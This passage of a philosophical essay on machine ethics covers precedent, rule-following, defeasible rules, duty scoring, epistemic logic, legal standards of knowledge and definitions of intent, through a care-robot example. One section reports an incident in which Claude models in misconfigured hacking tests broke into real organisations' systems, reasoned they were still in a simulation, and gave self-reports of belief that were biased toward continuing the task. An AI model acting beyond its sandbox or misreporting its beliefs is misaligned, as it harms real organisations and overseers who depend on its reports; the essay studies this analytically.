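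Courts nevertheless apply such rules every day, and one theory of how they do so looks suitable for machines. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), a proposal for checking legal arguments by computer, draws on the philosopher John Horty's work on precedent. Suppose a court has ruled that a moped is a vehicle because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. The court has ranked danger above recreation. A later court must apply the same ranking to a motorised scooter, and it must allow a child's tricycle, which gives no reason for a ban. An ambulance introduces a new reason, the emergency, which the earlier case did not rank, so the court is free to decide either way. Its decision then adds to the ranking and leaves slightly fewer cases in doubt.

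A hospital could build up precedents for its robots in the same way. If its ethics committee decides that a robot was right to take a second dose away from a confused patient, the committee ranks the danger of an overdose above the distress of a struggle. Other robots can apply this ranking to similar patients, and refer a case to the committee when it involves a reason the committee has never weighed.

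However, a committee may take a week to decide, and the woman can open the bottle in five seconds. Courts can hear both sides and correct their mistakes on appeal. Judges also have the authority to use discretion, which a robot's manufacturer lacks. The robot must also recognise which reasons are present. "Fast enough to endanger pedestrians" is easier to apply than "vehicle", but it too has borderline cases.

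### Rules for applying rules

Each rule that designers add to close a gap introduces new words that the robot must also be able to apply. They could define "harm" as damage to health, "damage" as a lasting loss of function, and "lasting" as more than a day, but the robot would then need a way to apply "health" and "function". Immanuel Kant recognised this problem in the eighteenth century. He argued that any logical rules for deciding what falls under a rule would need further rules, and concluded that judgment is a talent that can be practised but not taught.

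Ludwig Wittgenstein made the problem famous in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In his example, a teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes the correct numbers up to 1000 and then continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. The teacher can explain what "add 2" means, but the pupil may misunderstand the explanation too. If following a rule always required an interpretation, and every interpretation required another, nobody could follow a rule.

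A computer does not get stuck in this regress, because its circuits carry out an instruction without interpreting it. A program for adding 2 will produce some number after 1000, but that does not make the number correct. A detector that labels every bruise as harm is executing its code perfectly, and nothing in the code makes the label a mistake.

Philosophers disagree about where the standard for applying a rule correctly comes from. *Rails Invisibly Laid to Infinity* (Dodd, 2023) describes two extreme answers. One is that people's reactions to a case determine what the rule requires, and the other is that reality makes one way of continuing to apply the rule the simplest or most natural, whatever people think. John McDowell tried to find a position between them, but Dodd argues that McDowell's position still makes the standard depend too much on people.

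Wittgenstein's own response was that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it. They learn through examples and correction, and then carry on as others do. The regress therefore does not show that humans can do something machines cannot, though it does count against a design that relies on definitions alone. Engineers could instead train a neural network on cases that nurses have labelled, but a network that matches the nurses' labels on every training case may still label the next one differently from how they would, just as the pupil wrote 1004 after agreeing with the teacher about every earlier number.

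### Can anyone write morality down?

McDowell further argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that nobody can codify what a good person knows. However carefully someone writes the code, a case will eventually arise in which applying it mechanically is clearly wrong. A good nurse sees, without deducing it from a list of principles, that the woman's confusion matters more tonight than her wish to be left alone. On another night, it might matter less.

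One of McDowell's arguments concerns hard cases, in which people run out of reasons and can only tell each other, "You just don't see it." *Virtue and reason III* (2019), a lecture handout on McDowell, presents the argument as a dilemma. If moral reasoning is deduction from principles, a clever enough person could work out the answer from principles both sides accept, so the case is not hard. If the case is hard, people cannot find the answer just by applying rules correctly.

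The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that a case is hard because the present code has a gap, which people may then fill by agreeing on a new principle, as courts do with the ambulance. McDowell would expect another gap to appear later, and he is probably right. But a code with occasional gaps can still be useful if the machine does something safe when it meets one.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argued against autonomous weapons on the grounds that morality cannot be codified. Roughly, they argue that decisions in war require moral judgment, that no list of rules can replace this judgment, and that a machine can only follow such a list. They point out that many moral theories accept that rules cannot replace judgment. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that nobody can frame rules of conduct that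 need no exceptions. Even philosophers who think that right acts are those that follow the best rules accept that it takes sensitivity and imagination to tell whether a rule applies. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also object that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, which would still be an objection if its decisions were faultless.

They think there is a strong moral reason against using such weapons, but that other considerations could outweigh it, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, defends the opposite view and argues that machines could formulate and administer the law as well as enforce it.

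The weakest step in the argument is the claim that machines can only follow a list of rules. That is true of the ethical governor, but a trained network, or a language model that interprets a written rule, does not work from such a list. We would need other evidence to know whether these systems judge well. The argument is much stronger against rule-based machine ethics, which is built on explicit rules.

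Some philosophers also doubt that relying on rules is as crude as critics suggest. *Virtues and rules* describes attacks on "mechanical" ethics as one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy. People who follow a rule can make exceptions to it, and so can programs.

### Rules with exceptions

A defeasible rule holds unless an exception applies. "Birds fly" is the standard example, since we assume that a bird can fly until we learn that it is a penguin. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion that follows from the old ones, but in defeasible logics it can. A robot using such a logic can conclude that it should take the bottle, then change its conclusion when it learns that the doctor has approved an extra tablet.

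The programming language Catala, designed for writing laws as programs, has this structure built in. Each rule has a condition, a conclusion and a list of exceptions. Heydari and Leowald explain that if exactly one exception applies, it overrides the general rule. If none applies, the program draws the general conclusion when the condition holds and reports a gap when it does not. If two or more exceptions apply, the program reports a conflict. Writing French family benefit law in Catala exposed an error in the software that the benefits agency was using.

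A designer could write a rule for the bedroom in this form:

- General rule: if she reaches for the bottle within six hours of a dose, take it away.
- First exception: if the doctor has approved an extra tablet tonight, leave her alone.
- Second exception: if she has a tube or drip in that arm, call the nurse instead of pulling.

If the doctor has approved an extra tablet for a woman with a drip in her arm, both exceptions apply, so the program reports a conflict and the robot can ask the nurse what to do. This is better than using the First Law alone, which may leave a robot unable to decide when the reasons on both sides are equally strong. But the robot can detect conflicts only between exceptions that somebody has written down. If the house is on fire and the woman wants to take her medicine with her, no exception applies, so the robot follows the general rule and struggles with her over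 the bottle, delaying her escape.

Defenders of rule-based machines can reply that they never set out to codify all of morality. McDowell's argument is about everything a good person knows, whereas the care robot has to apply one rule about one patient's tablets. This reply works in most cases, because most evenings in a bedroom are alike. But the fire shows that even a narrow rule has exceptions that come from outside its subject. Designers can limit the harm from such exceptions by limiting the machine's powers. A robot that can only speak and call the nurse will do little damage when its rule doesn't fit the case, though it may also prevent fewer overdoses.

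### A Kantian machine

Kant's ethics seems to offer a way to avoid long lists of exceptions. His categorical imperative tests the principle behind an action, which he called its maxim. You may act on a maxim only if you can will that everyone act on it. In his best-known example, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, though he does not intend to. If everyone in need of money did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the man's plan could not work.

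In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers (2005) considered how a machine might apply the test. On one reading, the machine would state an action's maxim, turn it into a rule for everyone and look for a contradiction, then classify the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Powers warned that the test might then forbid almost nothing, because few maxims contradict themselves outright. The false promise leads to a contradiction only if the machine's program also includes the fact that people stop believing promises that others regularly break. Programmers would have to add such facts and supporting rules.

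In a later article, *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) compared three versions of the test. The first uses straightforward deduction, and the second uses commonsense reasoning that allows exceptions. The third treats moral deliberation like revising a set of beliefs, where the machine has to fit a new maxim in with those it already accepts.

All three versions start from a maxim, and the result depends on how somebody has worded it. Suppose the robot is about to pull the bottle out of the woman's hand. Its maxim could be "take things from people whenever you think you know better". If everyone did this, people would guard their belongings and the taking would no longer work, so the machine forbids it. But the same action also fits the maxim "take a second dose away from a patient who has forgotten the first". A world where everyone did this seems consistent, and most patients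 would be glad to live in it.

Almost any act could pass Kant's test if its maxim were described narrowly enough. If the maxim is to take a bottle from a woman in a blue nightdress at three minutes past nine, the universal rule would hardly ever apply, so it could not undermine anything. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made this objection in 1958, arguing that the test is useless without some way to decide which descriptions of an act are relevant. Kantians can answer that a person must test the maxim she really intends to act on. But a robot has no maxim until its designers, or software they have written, put one into words, and doing so requires interpreting the situation before the test begins.

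### Scoring the duties

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who first described the medicine-reminding robot, took a different approach and later developed it into a program called GenEth. They started from the view that people have several duties, each of which can outweigh another, and that ethicists often agree about particular cases even if they can't state the principle behind their answers. The program takes a set of cases with the agreed answers and infers a principle that fits them all.

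Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes an early test with the reminder robot, which has three duties, namely to ensure that the patient benefits from the medicine, to prevent the harm that missing it could cause, and to respect her autonomy. From the sample cases, the program learned that a robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect her welfare. The Andersons then installed this principle in a NAO robot.

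To apply such a principle, GenEth represents each action by the degree to which it satisfies or violates each duty. It subtracts the scores of one action from those of another and checks whether the differences reach certain minimum values. Suppose the scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction, and the robot is comparing two responses to the woman's reach at nine o'clock:

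| Duty | Challenge her decision | Accept her decision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | +1 | −2 | +3 |
| Promote her welfare | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Respect her autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |

Accepting scores +1 for welfare because the tablets would relieve her pain. Suppose the learned principle is that the robot should challenge her if the difference is at least 1 for preventing harm or at least 3 for welfare. The difference for preventing harm is 3, so the robot challenges her. Suppose another designer thinks an early dose is harmless for this patient and scores both actions 0 for preventing harm. That difference falls to 0, neither condition holds, and the robot accepts her decision. The principle and the arithmetic are the same in both cases, but the designers disagree about whether she is about to come to harm, which is the question the First Law left open.

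For the robot that Scientific American describes, an overseer, usually a physician, enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to develop, the greatest benefit of the medicine and how soon the patient would lose that benefit. The robot uses these figures to calculate how the levels for each duty change over time, and so when to remind the patient and when to notify the overseer. An overseer can supply these figures more easily than a number for how much a reminder intrudes on a particular woman, which depends partly on what she wants.

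The Andersons also propose that machines should not make autonomous decisions in kinds of situations about which ethicists disagree. This would keep robots out of much of the penumbra, but a robot would still have to recognise which kind of situation it is in. The reminder robot's duty to respect autonomy assumes an adult who is competent to decide, so the robot has to determine whether the woman is confused before it can give any weight to her remark that she knows what she is doing.

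## What would a machine have to know?

Asimov noticed that a robot can break the First Law without knowing it. In his novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), the detective Elijah Baley argues that people misquote the law. Under Baley's version, a robot may do nothing that "to its knowledge" will harm a human being, and may not "knowingly" allow one to come to harm.

This makes the law possible to obey. If a care robot mistakes the painkiller for water and the woman takes her second dose, the robot breaks the original First Law but not Baley's version, because it does not know that she is in danger.

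Baley also sees how a murderer could exploit the change. He could order one robot to stir a powder into a drink without telling it that the powder is poison, and order another to carry the drink to the victim. Neither robot would know enough to refuse. Robots can also cause harm this way when nobody intends it. A kitchen robot gives the woman her tablets at seven and fails to log them. The bedside robot finds no record of a dose and hands her two more at nine. Together they have given her an overdose without either one breaking Baley's law.

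### What avoids harm, and what seems to

A rule against harm can be read objectively, as requiring an agent to do what will in fact avoid harm, or subjectively, as requiring it to do what avoids harm as far as its evidence shows. The original First Law is most naturally read as objective, while Baley's version is subjective.

The two readings differ on whether a robot that tries and fails has broken the law, the question the students in Bergen raised. If the care robot reminds the woman of her earlier dose, but she does not hear the reminder because she has taken out her hearing aid, and she swallows the tablets, the robot has broken the objective rule. It has kept the subjective rule, provided its evidence supported speaking to her. If a faulty motor instead makes the robot's arm twitch and knock the bottle under the bed, the robot has kept the objective rule by accident.

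An agent often cannot use the objective reading to decide what to do. In a 1991 example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor can treat a skin complaint with any of three drugs. Drug A will relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the others would work better. The objective reading is still useful afterwards, when the patient's family or the robot's manufacturer wants to know what ought to have happened.

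"As far as its evidence shows" is also ambiguous, because a machine can have good evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. In the Tempe crash, the radar measurements showed something moving steadily across the road, but the software predicted that it would stand still. The software had reason to brake if we judge it by its measurements, but not if we judge it by its conclusions. The proofs by Dennis and colleagues about their robot's beliefs guarantee good behaviour only relative to the robot's conclusions. This is the weaker standard, and a designer who adopts it will excuse a robot for faulty reasoning.

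### Ruling out every alternative

Baley's law also needs a definition of knowledge. Epistemic logic, the mathematical study of knowledge, grew out of Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) and offers a precise one. An agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every situation the agent cannot rule out. In symbols, where K*p* means "the agent knows that *p*":

K*p* is true in situation *w* if and only if *p* is true in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from *w*.

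For example, at nine o'clock the robot sees the woman's hand on a bottle, but the label faces away, and she keeps both painkillers and vitamins by the bed. The robot knows that she is holding a bottle, because that is true whether the bottle contains painkillers or vitamins, but it does not know that she is holding painkillers.

This definition is very hard for a robot with noisy sensors to meet. The detector in the earlier example raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of harmless reaches. Whenever it raises an alarm, the robot could have received the same signal in a harmless situation, so it does not know that she is in danger. The same is true of a detector with one false alarm in a million. Under this definition the robot knows hardly anything about the world outside its own circuits, so Baley's law forbids very little.

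Designers can avoid this by leaving some situations out of the robot's model. If the dose log is always right in the model, a robot that reads the log knows when the woman last took her tablets. But when her daughter forgets to log a dose, the model omits the real situation, and what the robot "knows" is false.

The standard system of epistemic logic, called S5, also assumes that an agent who does not know something knows that it does not know it. A robot that mistakes the painkiller for water violates this assumption. It does not know that the bottle contains water, because that is false, but nothing in its program detects that it lacks this knowledge.

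In S5, agents also know everything that follows from what they know. Dennett's first robot knew that the bomb was on the wagon and that anything on the wagon would come with it, so by this standard it knew that it was pulling out the bomb. A robot with the complete code for an automatic switch would know whether the code could ever kill anyone, although Englert and colleagues showed that no program can work this out for all possible code. Because the definition leaves out the time it takes to reason, it is too generous about what agents can compute, even though it is too strict about their sensors.

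### Sure enough to know

A US appeals court ruled in *United States v. Jewell* (1976), as quoted by the legal research service Alexi, that in the common understanding people can know a fact without being absolutely certain of it. A designer might therefore count a statement as known when the robot's credence in it passes a high threshold, such as 99.9 per cent.

Now put the robot in charge of 1,000 hospital patients, and let it be 99.9 per cent sure of each one that she is safe. By this standard, it knows that the first patient is safe, that the second is safe, and so on to the last. It seems to follow that it knows they are all safe. But if the risks are independent, its credence that all of them are safe should be only

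0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The chance that at least one patient is in danger is 63 per cent. With 10,000 patients, it is about 99.995 per cent. The robot would then know that somebody is in danger, while also knowing, for each patient, that she is not in danger.

This is a version of the lottery problem, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99.9 per cent likely to lose, but they cannot all lose. In the hospital, how sure the robot should be that all the patients are safe depends on how the risks are related. If every patient is safe unless a shared batch of medicine is contaminated, the robot can be 99.9 per cent sure that they are all safe. If exactly one patient has been given the wrong drug, its credence that they are all safe should be zero.

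One response is to accept that the robot can know each of many things without knowing all of them together. It must then go back to the original probabilities whenever it combines its conclusions, so it gains little by labelling them "known". Another is that statistics alone never give knowledge, however high the probability. Many people would say that the owner of a lottery ticket does not know it will lose until she sees the result. A care robot with its camera off could be 99 per cent sure that the woman's next reach for the bottle is harmless, because 99 in 100 are. It seems wrong to say that the robot knows this without evidence about that particular reach.

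The second response is closer to how people use the word "know", but it is harder to program because someone has to specify which evidence is about the particular case. When deciding what to do, a robot can often manage without the word and instead use a threshold based on how bad each kind of mistake would be. It can't do this when the rule it has to apply contains the word "knowingly".

### The doctor and her sick neighbour

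*The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation* (Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, 2006) makes an agent's knowledge part of the definition of a duty. In its main example, Uma is a doctor whose neighbour Sam is ill. She has no obligation to treat him until his daughter Ann comes to her house and tells her about his illness.

Their model represents everything that could happen as a set of histories, which are sequences of events such as Sam vomiting, Ann telling Uma and Uma treating Sam. Each person sees only some of the events. Ann sees her father vomit, but Uma doesn't, so Uma cannot tell the histories in which he is ill from those in which he is well. Each history also has a value:

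| | Uma treats Sam | Uma does not treat Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Sam is ill | 1 | 0 |
| Sam is well | 1 | 2 |

Offering to treat a healthy man scores lower than leaving him alone because it embarrasses the doctor. An action is good at a given moment if all the best continuations of the history include it. An agent is obliged to perform an action if she *knows* it is good, meaning that it is good in every history she cannot rule out. Before Ann's visit, treating Sam is good in some of these histories and not in others, so Uma has no obligation. The model contains no history in which Ann lies, so her message rules out all the histories in which Sam is well. Treating him is good in all those that remain, so Uma is now obliged to do it.

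Here "good" corresponds to the objective reading and "obliged" to the subjective one. If Sam is ill and Uma has not heard about it, treating him is good, but she is not obliged to do it.

The logic also gives Ann a duty. She knows that her father is ill, that Uma does not know, and that Uma would treat him if she did, so Ann tells her in all the best continuations. A similar duty would have prevented the two care robots' accidental overdose by requiring the kitchen robot to tell the bedside robot about the seven o'clock dose. But the kitchen robot could work out this duty only if it knew that the bedside robot did not know about the dose and might act without knowing. The murderer's first robot has no such reason to warn the second, because it does not know that the powder is poison.

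Uma's obligation to Sam lasts until somebody treats him, because new information can only shrink the set of histories she has to consider. Pacuit and colleagues needed a weaker kind of obligation for cases in which new information removes a duty. In their example, Uma is about to inject a patient with the drug that usually works best, but a nurse, Rebecca, knows that this patient is allergic to it. Uma has a default obligation to give the usual drug, because doing so is best in all the histories she considers most plausible. When Rebecca tells her about the allergy, Uma rules out those histories and becomes obliged to give a different drug. Grossi et al. (2021) later modelled the case of Uma and Sam in a logic with a special operator for such changes.

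A default obligation suits a robot with noisy sensors better than an absolute one, because the robot can act on what is plausible and revise its conclusions later. But the logic uses only the order of the values, not the size of the gaps between them. If Sam is probably well but has a small chance of a burst appendix, he is well in the most plausible histories, so Uma has no default obligation even to knock on his door. If the threshold for acting depended on how bad each mistake would be, she would have to go at once.

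Several agents can also all fail to act when each of them knows about the danger. Pacuit and colleagues discuss the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which 38 neighbours reportedly saw or heard without calling the police (later investigations found that this number was greatly exaggerated). On their analysis, each neighbour knew that somebody ought to call, but in some of the best possible courses of events somebody else did, so no individual had even a default obligation to call. Two robots that both see a patient collapse could fail to help for the same reason, unless their designers have decided in advance which one should respond.

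### When ignorance is no excuse

If a robot has duties only when it knows about a danger, it can avoid them by not looking. Pacuit and colleagues recognise that some agents cannot use ignorance as an excuse. A hospital, for example, must be aware of a patient's condition at all times, so if she has a heart attack, it cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody noticed. They leave this duty out of their formal treatment and regard it as a matter of designing the hospital's procedures and incentives.

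Writing such a duty in logic is harder than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)* uses the example of a bank guard, Jones, who ought to know that someone is robbing the bank. Nobody can know something false, so "Jones knows that someone is robbing the bank" implies that someone is. In standard logics of obligation, anything implied by what ought to be the case also ought to be the case, so someone ought to be robbing the bank. By the same reasoning, if the care robot ought to know that the woman is taking a second dose, then she ought to be taking one. A designer can avoid this by writing that the robot ought to know *whether* she is taking a second dose, which implies only that she either is or isn't.

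Criminal law takes a more practical approach. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template many US states have drawn on, distinguishes several states of mind. One of them, purpose, raises the separate question of intent. A person knowingly causes a result if he is aware that it is practically certain. He is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if he should have been aware of such a risk. Recklessness and negligence also require conduct that falls far below what is expected of a law-abiding or reasonable person.

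The Code sets a lower standard for knowing a fact than for knowing a result. A person knows that a fact exists if he is aware of a "high probability" that it does, unless he actually believes it does not. Marcus explains in *Model Penal Code section 2.02(7) and willful blindness* that the drafters wanted to cover a person who is aware that something is probably true but does not find out. The standard example is a courier who suspects that his suitcase contains drugs and takes care not to open it.

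By this test, a care robot that is 90 per cent sure the woman is holding painkillers would know that she is. If it then turned its camera away, its remaining doubt would be no excuse. The exception protects a robot that mistakes the painkiller for water, because it actually believes there is no danger. In *United States v. Jesus Cano*, where the main issue at trial was whether Cano knew what was in the envelopes he was carrying, the appeals court emphasised that a jury should hear the exception as well as the rule.

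The murderer's robots are in a similar position to Cano. A robot that stirs what it thinks is sugar into a drink does not know that it is helping to poison someone. If it was told to stir in an unlabelled powder and tell nobody, a robot with some common sense might be aware of a high probability that something was wrong. Under the test, it would then count as knowing, unless it asked what the powder was and got a believable answer.

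States disagree about the test. The Delaware Code's *Knowledge of high probability* (2025) repeats it almost word for word. Missouri's legislature left it out, and in a decision reproduced by Open Casebook, a court concluded that the prosecution had to prove a defendant actually knew that a child was under seventeen. In Wisconsin, "knowing" a fact requires only believing that it exists, according to a comparison of state laws by the North Dakota Legislature. Designers who put "knowingly" into a robot's rule would have to choose among these meanings, and the Code doesn't specify how high the probability must be.

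The US Supreme Court drew a narrower line in *Global-Tech* (2011). Childs (2024), in *Willful Blindness*, quotes the Court's description of a wilfully blind defendant as someone who takes deliberate actions to avoid confirming a high probability of wrongdoing. A robot's manufacturer may have a motive to avoid bad news even if the robot has none. An engineer who turns off the dose log because too many alarms hurt sales fits the Court's description better than the robot does.

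These tests are for deciding when ignorance deserves the same blame as knowledge. A designer needs to know when the robot should look again, which can be much earlier. Suppose, as before, that an overdose counts as 100 units of harm and needlessly taking the bottle as 25. At a credence of 16 per cent that the reach is dangerous, the expected harm is 0.16 × 100, or 16 units, if the robot holds back, and 0.84 × 25, or 21 units, if it takes the bottle. If reading the label and the dose log would settle the matter in time, the robot could avoid both mistakes, so the check is worth up to 16 units. At a credence of 1 per cent, it is worth at most 1 unit, and at 99 per cent at most a quarter of a unit.

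In general, if *p* is the credence, *H* the harm prevented and *C* the burden of a needless interference, a check that settles the matter is worth making when its own burden is less than both *pH* and (1 − *p*)*C*. Glancing at a label takes almost no effort, so the robot should look even when its credence is only 16 per cent.

### Knowing and carrying information

All of this assumes that a machine can know things at all. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of a room, but few people would say that it knows how warm the room is. Sceptics argue that a robot is only a more complicated thermometer. Its program changes state when the bottle appears, and the people who read its output supply the meaning. John Searle's Chinese room argument (1980) supports this view. A man who speaks no Chinese could follow a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols well enough to write answers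 that seemed fluent, without understanding a word.

Fred Dretske left more room for machines in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), where he took knowledge to be belief caused by information. On this account, a thermometer knows nothing because it has no beliefs. A machine would therefore need beliefs to know anything, and Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as though it does. On his view, a thermostat and a person differ only in degree.

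For a rule such as Baley's, it is more useful to distinguish machines by what they can do with their information. A smoke alarm can only sound, but a care robot that has the time of the last dose might use it to warn the woman, delay the next reminder, answer her daughter's question and correct the nurse's chart. If it does all this reliably, it seems reasonable to say that it knows when she took her tablets, in the sense that a rule about its conduct requires. If we insisted on conscious understanding and machines turned out to lack it, Baley's law would permit every robot to do anything.

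Sceptics have a stronger case about blame. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a reckless person "consciously disregards" a risk, and the fact that attributing beliefs to a machine helps predict its behaviour is weak evidence that it is conscious. A designer can set this problem aside because the robot's rule is meant to protect the woman whether or not anyone could fairly punish the robot. But even someone who accepts that machines have beliefs needs a way to find out what those beliefs are.

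### What the models took to be real

A recent case shows how hard this can be. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the computer systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. In these tests, a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

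Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models judged whether the systems they reached were real. An internal research model treated the computers as simulated for most of its run, then concluded that its target was real and stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificates securing its connections and partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

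In July, Anthropic attributed the break-ins mainly to these false beliefs. Six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it withdrew part of this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements about them.

Its researchers had compared what Mythos 5 said with the evidence it had and what it did. They showed fresh copies of the model the responses it had received from other computers, one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the responses to be signs of a real system, whereas the original had clearly done so in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers also edited the evidence to look more real and reran the model from the point where it was about to settle on its plan. The share of runs in which it said its target might be real rose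 from 11 per cent to about 88 per cent, but it was about as likely as before to act outside its test environment. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet always stopped it from carrying out its original plan.

These results come from a company's study of its own models, and other models did much of the grading, but they are still better evidence than the statements alone. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, and did not conclude that it had secretly known the truth. It described the model's reasoning as biased towards continuing the task. Under the *Model Penal Code*'s test, much would depend on whether the model "actually believed" that its targets were simulated. The experiments do not settle that, but they show more clearly that the evidence should have made the model doubt its situation much more than it did.

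In one follow-up, the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was continuing, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent, although it had received no new evidence. Even the lower figure would have justified checking before an attack that might harm real people.

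## What would intent require of a machine?

Many moral rules depend on intent. A surgeon and a robber may make the same cut in a man's abdomen, but we call one surgery and the other assault, partly because of what each was trying to do. On the traditional definition, a lie requires an intention to deceive, and a person can be guilty of attempted murder even if the victim is unhurt.

The First Law does not mention intent, so read literally it forbids a surgical robot from operating. Designers could amend it to forbid only intentional injury. Suppose the care robot bruises the woman's hand while pushing it away from the pill bottle. If the robot intended the bruise, it has broken the amended law. To determine whether it did, we need a definition of intention that can apply to a machine.

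### Intention as commitment

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is a commitment that guides further planning. A man may want both to visit his sister on Sunday and to stay in bed. Once he intends to visit her, he looks up the trains, turns down an invitation to lunch and, if the train is cancelled, looks for a bus.

Bratman used this account to separate what people intend from what they merely expect. Two bomber pilots know that their bombs will kill children. One wants the deaths because they will terrify the enemy, while the other is attacking a munitions factory next to a school. If the children were evacuated, the first pilot would have to find out where they had gone, but the second would still bomb the factory.

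The e-puck robot that kept switching between two people in danger had no intentions in Bratman's sense, because it re-evaluated its options every half second and kept no record of which person it had chosen to save.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned Bratman's idea into logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Their central notion is a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if three things hold:

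- It wants *p* to become true.
- It believes that *p* is not true yet.
- It will not give up the goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

Intending an action means, roughly, having a persistent goal of doing it knowingly. In a more flexible version of this definition, the agent can also give up the goal when its reason for it disappears. A care robot committed to stopping a dose would need the flexible version, because the doctor might call to allow an extra tablet.

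Cohen and Levesque's logic also allows an agent to expect a side effect without intending it. In their example, a woman with a toothache decides to have the tooth filled and believes that this will hurt. If she learned about anaesthetics, she would stop expecting the pain but would still want the filling, so she never had a persistent goal of being in pain.

The logic suits a robot whose programmers give it explicit goals and plans. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) point out in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* that it cannot represent how much an agent values each outcome or what the agent would have done if the facts had been different. Their own definition is based on both.

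### The counterfactual test

The basic idea is simple. An agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. To apply the test, we imagine that the outcome will occur anyway and ask whether some other action would then be at least as good for the agent. Let *a* be the action it took, *a*′ an alternative and *O* a set of outcomes. The agent intends to affect *O* if

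EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′, with *O* fixed as it would be under *a*)

and no smaller part of *O* would be enough. EU is expected utility, the average value of the results weighted by their probability.

Suppose the care robot can either push or stand still, and it assigns a value of 100 to stopping the dose, −20 to a bruise and −1 to the effort of pushing. Pushing then has a total value of 79.

| Fixed in advance | Value of standing still | At least as good as pushing? |
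|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The dose is stopped | 100 | Yes |
| The hand is bruised | −20 | No |
| Both | 80 | Yes |

If something else were certain to stop the dose, the robot would not push, so it intends to stop the dose. If her hand were certain to be bruised anyway, the robot would still push, so the bruise is a side effect. If both outcomes were certain, as in the last row, the robot would again have no reason to push, but only because the stopped dose is one of them. This is why the definition requires the smallest sufficient set.

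The definition allows for sets because an agent can have more than one reason for acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man, Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If either were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. He would have no reason to plant it only if both deaths were certain, so he intends both.

Under the same definition, an agent intends the action itself only if it has at least one alternative and expects none to be better. If a faulty motor makes the care robot's arm twitch and strike the woman, the robot did not intend the blow, because it had no alternative at that moment.

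Whether the robot intends a harm can depend on which variables are used to describe the situation. Suppose it squeezes the woman's wrist until the pain makes her drop the bottle. If the model has a single variable for both the pain and the damage to her wrist, the robot intends both, because hurting her wrist is how it stops the dose. If the model has separate variables for the pain and the bruise that follows, the robot intends only the pain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same effect in a version of the trolley problem where the trolley stops only because it hits a man on a side track. If the model uses one variable for the collision and the man's death, the person who pulls the lever intends his death, but if it uses two, that person intends only the collision. They think a single variable is appropriate when the agent cannot imagine one event without the other. Whether a robot can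 do so depends on which variables its designers included.

The intentions we attribute to an agent also depend on which alternatives we compare its choice with. In another of their examples, a man can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save only George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He values each life at 10, the shoes at 10.5 and the trouble of a rescue at −1. Saving George is worth 9 to him and saving the other two 8.5, so he saves George. Compared with doing nothing, he intended only to save George, but compared with saving Tom and Jim, he also intended to spare his shoes. If a robot made the same choice, a manufacturer that left saving Tom and Jim off the list of alternatives would make the robot's motives look better than they were.

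### Intentions in particular circumstances

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) adapted the test for AI agents and corrected what they saw as two faults. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first find the variables that an agent intends to affect, then count the best value the agent thinks possible as the intended outcome. This works for a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation, because the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death. It fails for a program that recommends videos and is rewarded for the time people spend watching. The best result for the program is that a user falls asleep with the video running. The program cannot cause this, but the older definition counts it as the only kind of "watching" the program intends, and excludes the ordinary case in which the program shows something addictive and the user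 keeps watching.

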